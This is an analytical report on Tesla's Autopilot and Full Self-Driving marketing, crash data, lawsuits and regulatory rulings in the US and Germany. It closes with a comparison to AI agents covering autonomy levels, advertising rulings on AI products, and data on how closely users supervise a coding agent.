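NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) concludes that there was a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. This is the closest the agency comes to finding that drivers misunderstood the system, but the crash data cannot establish that much. A driver who goes five seconds without braking for a visible hazard is almost certainly not paying attention to it, but the car's logs do not record why. Huang's crash would fit the pattern in the frontal group, although he had good reason to distrust the system.

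NHTSA's inference has some merit. Looking away for ten seconds at motorway speed makes sense only to a driver who expects the car to cope, so the behaviour is some evidence of an inflated expectation. But people also text while driving cars with no automation, without believing that those cars can drive themselves. The 956 crashes include no comparison group of such drivers, so they cannot show on their own how much of the inattention Autopilot caused. The case for a design problem also rests on the comparison with rival systems.

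The 111 accidental override crashes fit mode confusion better. Of the 55 that NHTSA examined in most detail, 43 ended in a crash less than five seconds after the override. A driver in that position wrongly believes the automated steering is still on, a mistake that has little to do with the product's name. The crashes on slippery roads are more ambiguous, because Tesla advised against using the system in such conditions and a driver may have missed that advice or ignored it.

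### Tesla's crash rates

Tesla's main defence of Autopilot is that cars using it crash less often. For the first quarter of 2024, Tesla reported one crash for every 7.63 million miles driven with Autopilot on, and one for every 955,000 miles driven without it. Drivers use Autopilot largely on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile, so the type of road could explain much of the gap.

A 2017 NHTSA report found that crashes in which airbags deployed fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed automatic steering. This seemed to support Tesla, but the figure didn't measure the safety of driving with Autopilot on. It compared all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was on, and only about a third of the cars had any mileage from before installation.

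By 2024, NHTSA considered the true crash rate on Autopilot uncertain. Tesla learns of crashes mainly from data its cars send, and a car can send it only if it has a mobile connection and its antenna survives the impact. Tesla mostly receives this data only when airbags or similar devices fire, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to the police. Investigators found crashes on Autopilot that Tesla had not learned of this way. The missing crashes would make Autopilot look safer than it is, although a fair comparison would also require an estimate of how many crashes are missing from the data on driving without it.

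The same gaps make it hard to rank Tesla against its rivals, most of which learn of crashes when customers file claims. NHTSA therefore did not rely on a simple comparison of crash counts. The data came into further doubt in 2025, when the agency began auditing whether Tesla was complying with the order that requires manufacturers to report crashes. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) refers to numerous reports that Tesla filed several months or more after the crash.

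Even perfectly accurate crash rates would not show whether misunderstanding contributed to crashes. Autopilot could prevent more crashes than it causes and still contribute to some because drivers overestimate it.

### The Benavides verdict

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h). It killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

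McGee survived and told a jury that he had trusted the technology too much, and had believed that the car would warn him and brake if it detected something ahead. No other driver in these cases left so clear a statement of a false belief about the system's abilities. However, he testified years later and had an obvious interest in sharing the blame. His testimony also does not show that he misunderstood his own duty. In Singer and Jenness's experiment, too, drivers who knew that they had to pay attention could still expect too much of the car.

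Tesla argued that McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's control of its speed. In August 2025 the jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla and the rest on McGee. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The law firm WSHB, writing from the defence side, describes this as the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. A jury can reach such a verdict because of a car's design or warnings, so the result does not establish that the name misled McGee.

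Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, and several groups filed briefs supporting it in July. The Washington Legal Foundation argues in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to justify punishment, and that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. Electrek reports that Florida's attorney general has also sided with Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief, lists the case as pending.

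### Since the recall

On the day NHTSA closed EA22-002, it opened a new query, RQ24-009, into whether the recall's software update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and concerns from the agency's own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse that part. Complacent drivers are probably among the least likely to choose stricter monitoring.

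Two more inquiries concern Full Self-Driving (FSD). In October 2024, NHTSA began investigating crashes in which FSD was on and glare, fog or dust reduced visibility. Electrek reports that the agency has since upgraded this to an engineering analysis of 3.2 million cars. In October 2025, NHTSA opened another inquiry into traffic violations by cars using FSD, such as running red lights. Both inquiries are mainly about what the software does, but they also bear on supervision. A driver who expects FSD to cope with fog will be slower to take over, and a sudden turn into oncoming traffic may leave even an attentive driver too little time.

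In June 2026 a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Katy, Texas, and killed a 76-year-old woman. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which overrode Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. The crash is therefore a poor example of a driver relying too much on the car. The driver could have pressed the wrong pedal or been confused about what the car was doing, and the pedal's position doesn't show which.

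## What may sellers say about autonomy, in cars and in AI products?

A regulator enforcing advertising law has to show that a product's name was likely to mislead buyers, but does not have to prove that the name caused a crash. A company's own website can be enough evidence that the name was likely to mislead. California brought the most detailed case of this kind against Tesla. There are fewer rulings on AI products, and most concern how well a product works, with little about how closely its user must supervise it.

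### The California case

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses companies to make and sell cars in the state. It began investigating Tesla's advertising in May 2021 and filed its case in July 2022. California DMV's *Accusation* (2022), which concerns Tesla's dealer licence, objects to four things that Tesla published, mainly on its website, between May 2021 and July 2022:

- the name "Autopilot";
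- the name "Full Self-Driving Capability";
- a description of the system as designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat";
- a passage telling owners that they need only get in and name a destination, and the car would find the route, drive there through city streets and motorways, and park itself after they got out.

The DMV argued that these names told buyers that the cars would drive themselves, which the cars could not do. Tesla's website stated that the features "require active driver supervision and do not make the vehicle autonomous". In the DMV's view, this disclaimer contradicted the claims but did not correct them. The department asked for Tesla's licence to be suspended or revoked, and for restitution where it applied.

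The DMV's later press releases date the accusations to November 2023 because the DMV filed an amended complaint that month, according to TTNews' *California Set to Suspend Tesla Sales Over Autopilot*. In June 2024 Tesla asked the administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, for a dismissal. She refused without ruling on the merits of the case, because the DMV had not yet had a chance to present its evidence, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024).

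The hearing ran from 21 to 25 July 2025. By then the DMV could also cite a newer state law against names that would lead a reasonable person to believe a car is self-driving. Trellis's *California DMV Seeks Suspension of Tesla’s Licenses Over Self-Driving Claims* reports that legislators drafted the law partly because of Tesla's names.

The judge issued her proposed decision on 20 November. Her test, quoted in Daily Dot's *California may suspend Tesla sales after judge flags “autopilot” as misleading*, was what "a reasonable consumer likely would" believe. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* reports that she considered Tesla's wording along with surveys of people who had seen it. She found "Autopilot" ambiguous and misleading, though not plainly false, because a reasonable person could think that a car on Autopilot did not need the driver's constant attention. She found "Full Self-Driving"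 to be "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual".

She proposed suspending both of Tesla's licences for 30 days. She rejected restitution because nobody had calculated buyers' losses and doing so would be impractical.

On 16 December 2025 the DMV adopted her findings but softened the penalties. According to California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), it permanently stayed the suspension of Tesla's manufacturer's licence, so the company's Californian factory would not have to close. It gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" or lose its dealer licence for 30 days. Some press reports say 90 days.

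California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) announced on 17 February that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and would keep both licences. Tesla had gone further than the order required and ended Autopilot as a product throughout the US and Canada. Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026) notes that this also steered owners towards FSD, which Tesla was moving to a $99 monthly subscription.

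It is a little odd that Tesla had to give up "Autopilot", which the judge found merely ambiguous, but still uses most of the name she found false. The DMV accepted "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" because the last word makes clear to buyers that they must supervise. But "Full Self-Driving" still means the opposite, and the DMV had argued in 2022 that a contradiction of this kind does not cure a misleading label.

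### Tesla's defence

Tesla's oldest argument is that it uses "autopilot" correctly. In 2016 it said that for decades the word had meant a support system that works under a human pilot's direct supervision. Electrek's *Tesla is being pressured by Germany and California DMV* supports this by citing American aviation guidance, which tells pilots that they "must maintain vigilance over the system".

This is a fair account of what the word means to pilots. But the judge's test concerned what car buyers would believe, and Christopher Hart of the NTSB had already warned that drivers might read the word differently. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, testified as an expert witness for the plaintiffs in the Benavides trial. According to Insurance Journal's *Tesla to Fight California’s Claim It Overhypes Autopilot* (2025), she told the jury that the name creates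 "inappropriate confidence" because autopilots work so well in aircraft, and people expect the same of the car. The telephone survey, in which "Autopilot" drew the most false beliefs of any name, is consistent with her testimony.

The aviation argument doesn't help defend the name "Full Self-Driving", for which Tesla made two other arguments. It said that no reasonable person would take the name literally, and that "Capability" referred to what the cars would be able to do after future software updates. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if buyers were paying thousands of dollars for a future capability, they presumably took the promise of self-driving seriously. The judge rejected the claim that Tesla was only describing its intentions, because Tesla had written its description in the present tense.

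Tesla also says that it warned everyone. It repeatedly tells drivers in its marketing and manuals that they must supervise. According to heise's *Tesla sues California agency over FSD false advertising ruling*, Tesla maintains that nobody can buy or use the features without seeing these warnings. This is probably its best argument, and a German appeal court accepted a version of it. The argument is weaker about safety than about purchases, because in Singer and Jenness's experiment the promotional description raised people's confidence in the car even though nearly everyone took in the warning.

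Tesla also argued that the state had waited too long. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* reports that Tesla said it had relied on the DMV's "implicit approval" of names it had used openly since 2014 and 2016, and that the department had never told it they might be a problem. This is hard to accept in full, because Tesla had some notice from a rule the DMV proposed in 2016 that would have banned "autopilot" from advertising for driver assistance. Even so, the DMV took a long time to act on names it believed endangered people.

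After the decision, Tesla objected that "not one single customer came forward to say there's a problem". Its objection to the kind of evidence the DMV used had some merit, but the judge was deciding what a reasonable consumer would believe, and surveys measure that more directly than customer complaints do. A driver who wrongly believes that the car can handle a situation has no reason to complain until it fails. Tesla's free-speech argument also depends on what a reasonable consumer would believe, because Tesla claimed protection for speech that is "truthful and nonmisleading".

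Tesla sued the DMV on 13 February 2026, four days before the department confirmed that the company had complied. By then Tesla was no longer at much risk of a suspension, so the suit is mainly about the finding of false advertising. Gizmodo's *Tesla Goes After California DMV, Suing Over False Advertising Decision* reports that Tesla objects to being "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled a false advertiser and says it was denied due process. Tesla also argues that the name "Autopilot" is not unambiguously false. The judge had agreed on that point, so the court would have to decide whether an ambiguous name can still break the law.

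Buyers who sued Tesla themselves have had more difficulty. In August 2025 a federal judge let some of them sue as a class, reasoning that almost anyone spending thousands of dollars on the packages would have read Tesla's web page about them, according to *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025). An appeals court reversed this in October 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes* reports that the court saw no proof that every class member had seen the same statement about the cars' hardware. The court did not decide whether Tesla's statement was true.

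### Germany

In October 2016, Germany's motor transport authority, the KBA, asked Tesla to drop "Autopilot" from its advertising "in order to prevent misunderstandings and false expectations", according to DW's *Germany to Tesla* (2016). Tesla defended the name and kept it.

The Wettbewerbszentrale, a German body that brings cases against unfair competition, then took Tesla to court. A Munich court banned the name in the summer of 2020, but Automobilwoche reported that Tesla could keep using it during the appeal. A higher court in Munich reversed the ruling in October 2021. According to Loveday (2022), in *Tesla Reportedly Wins Autopilot & FSD Marketing Lawsuit In Germany*, it did so because any visitor to Tesla's website could learn that the cars were not fully autonomous. However, Tesla had to give expected dates for features it advertised as coming soon.

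The Munich appeal court and the California judge reached different conclusions from much the same facts. The Munich court assumed that buyers read beyond the name, which is plausible when they are spending tens of thousands of euros. The California judge gave more weight to the impression the name itself makes. A passenger, a second-hand buyer or someone borrowing the car may know little except the name, so California's approach fits the safety problem better, even if the German one describes the original purchase well.

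Germany eventually secured a name change through negotiation. Tesla wanted approval to offer FSD across the European Union. Dutch regulators had approved a more restricted version in April 2026 but stated that "a vehicle with FSD Supervised is not self-driving", according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops ‘Self-Driving’ Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). On 6 October, Germany's transport ministry called the name misleading because the system does not take over the whole driving task. The ministry said Tesla had offered in September to rename the system "Tesla Assisted Driving".

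In *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, Lambert (2026) describes the European name change as part of a deal under which Germany supports EU-wide approval and the system may exceed the speed limit by no more than 10%. On its German page, Tesla still promises to take drivers "almost anywhere" under supervision and ends by announcing that the future is autonomous. Tesla has not changed the name in the United States.

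Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers reserve particular marketing terms for vehicles authorised as self-driving, and makes it an offence to market other vehicles in ways likely to confuse people about whether they are self-driving.

### Levels for AI agents

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that uses tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a task in several steps. Sellers call many agents autonomous, but no equivalent of J3016 has settled what they are promising when they use the word.

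*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels defined by the user's role. Like SAE International, it separates autonomy from ability. A very capable agent can have little autonomy if its developer designed it to ask before acting. The table applies the paper's user roles to an agent that writes software.

| Level and user's role | How the work is divided | Example with a coding agent |
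|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user directs, and the agent helps on request | It writes a function when the programmer asks for one |
| 2. Collaborator | Both plan and work, passing tasks back and forth | It and the programmer take turns editing a file |
| 3. Consultant | The agent leads but asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | It plans a change and asks which database to use |
| 4. Approver | The agent works alone but asks when it is stuck or a step is risky | It edits freely but asks before deleting data |
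| 5. Observer | The agent works alone, and the user can watch and stop it | It finishes the job while the programmer has a log and a stop button |

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a fault in a shop's checkout page. If the programmer has to approve each step, the agent proposes an edit and waits for permission, then does the same before running the tests. If approval is switched off, it edits the files, runs the tests, corrects its own mistakes and presents a finished change. The programmer has moved from close involvement to Level 5 by changing one setting, while using the same underlying model.

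The first arrangement is hard to classify. The programmer is approving things, but an approver in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's sense is asked only about the exceptions. A programmer who reads every edit and redirects the work is closer to a collaborator. One who clicks "yes" without reading behaves like an observer but is still formally the supervisor, much as an inattentive driver at SAE Level 2 is still the driver.

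The level numbers could also mislead buyers if sellers used them for AI agents. In a Level 4 car the person is a passenger, but a Level 4 agent still needs its user to approve risky steps, so buyers who know the car levels would expect too much of the agent. Sellers could avoid this problem by using the role names instead.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang also suggest "autonomy certificates", in which an outside body would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its abilities and surroundings. Under J3016 the maker assigns the level, so a certificate would give buyers a more independent rating, but someone would first have to work out how to test agents for one.

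### Rulings on AI products

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, finalised an order against DoNotPay in February 2025. DoNotPay had sold an online subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output was as good as a human lawyer's. The order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

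The order came from a settlement, so no court tested the FTC's reasoning. It is mainly about quality, but calling software a lawyer also suggests that users needn't supervise it, because people hire lawyers so that they don't have to check the work themselves. The FTC's demand for evidence is stricter in one respect than California's treatment of Tesla, because a warning to check the documents would not make up for the missing tests.

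A case against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for drive-through ordering, deals with autonomy more directly. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto had misled investors by claiming that its product eliminated the need for human order-taking. Most orders needed human intervention. A regulator can check that claim by counting orders, which is much easier than working out what buyers understand by "autopilot".

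The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body for American advertisers, reviewed Microsoft's advertising for Copilot in June 2025. Microsoft had used the name for AI assistants in several products, and the division found that people would not necessarily understand how these assistants differed. It recommended that Microsoft disclose the limits of one of them, Business Chat, which needed extra manual steps to do some of what Copilot did inside programs such as Word. It also objected to a productivity claim because the supporting study had measured whether users felt more productive. Microsoft disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to follow the voluntary recommendations.

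The name "Copilot" is more modest than "Autopilot", since a copilot works under a captain. But the division was concerned that this one name covered products with different abilities. Tesla's use of "Full Self-Driving" for both supervised private cars and driverless taxis raises a similar problem, with more at stake.

### How closely users supervise agents

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, includes data on how much autonomy users give its coding agent, Claude Code. New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users who had run around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between one instruction and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

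The growth in automatic approval looks like the complacency that worries car safety researchers, but experienced users also interrupt more often. Anthropic's explanation is that they stop checking each step and instead watch for trouble, stepping in when they see it. This is plausible, since someone who approves each action has less need to interrupt. But the logs record only clicks and messages, so they don't show whether a user who didn't interrupt was paying attention. The experienced users may also have been more confident programmers from the start.

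An AI agent can help keep people involved by asking questions. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. A driver using an SAE Level 2 system cannot count on such prompts. An agent can miss its own mistakes, so its questions are useful but do not replace checking its work.

### Where the comparison with cars fails

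Driving is one task, so J3016 can define six levels of automation that apply to every car. An AI agent, however, might repair a web page and reorganise a customer database on the same day, and its user may be able to judge only the first job at a glance. A driver knows roughly what to expect from "Level 2, on motorways", but "approver, on software" covers too many kinds of work to be as useful.

A coding agent's errors can also take longer to notice than a car's. A driver approaching a stopped lorry has a few seconds to react, and it is soon clear whether the car braked. A coding agent can introduce a security flaw that passes every test and goes unnoticed for months. Watching the agent as it works might not reveal the flaw, so a supervisor may need to review the code later or have someone else try to attack it.

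In other ways, agents are easier to supervise than cars. A programmer can pause an agent, read its work the next day and often restore the old version if the work is bad. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible, although it relied on its own model to classify them. Leaving an agent alone for an hour can therefore be quite reasonable if somebody checks the result before it matters, but a driver can't wait until the end of a motorway journey to check what the car did.
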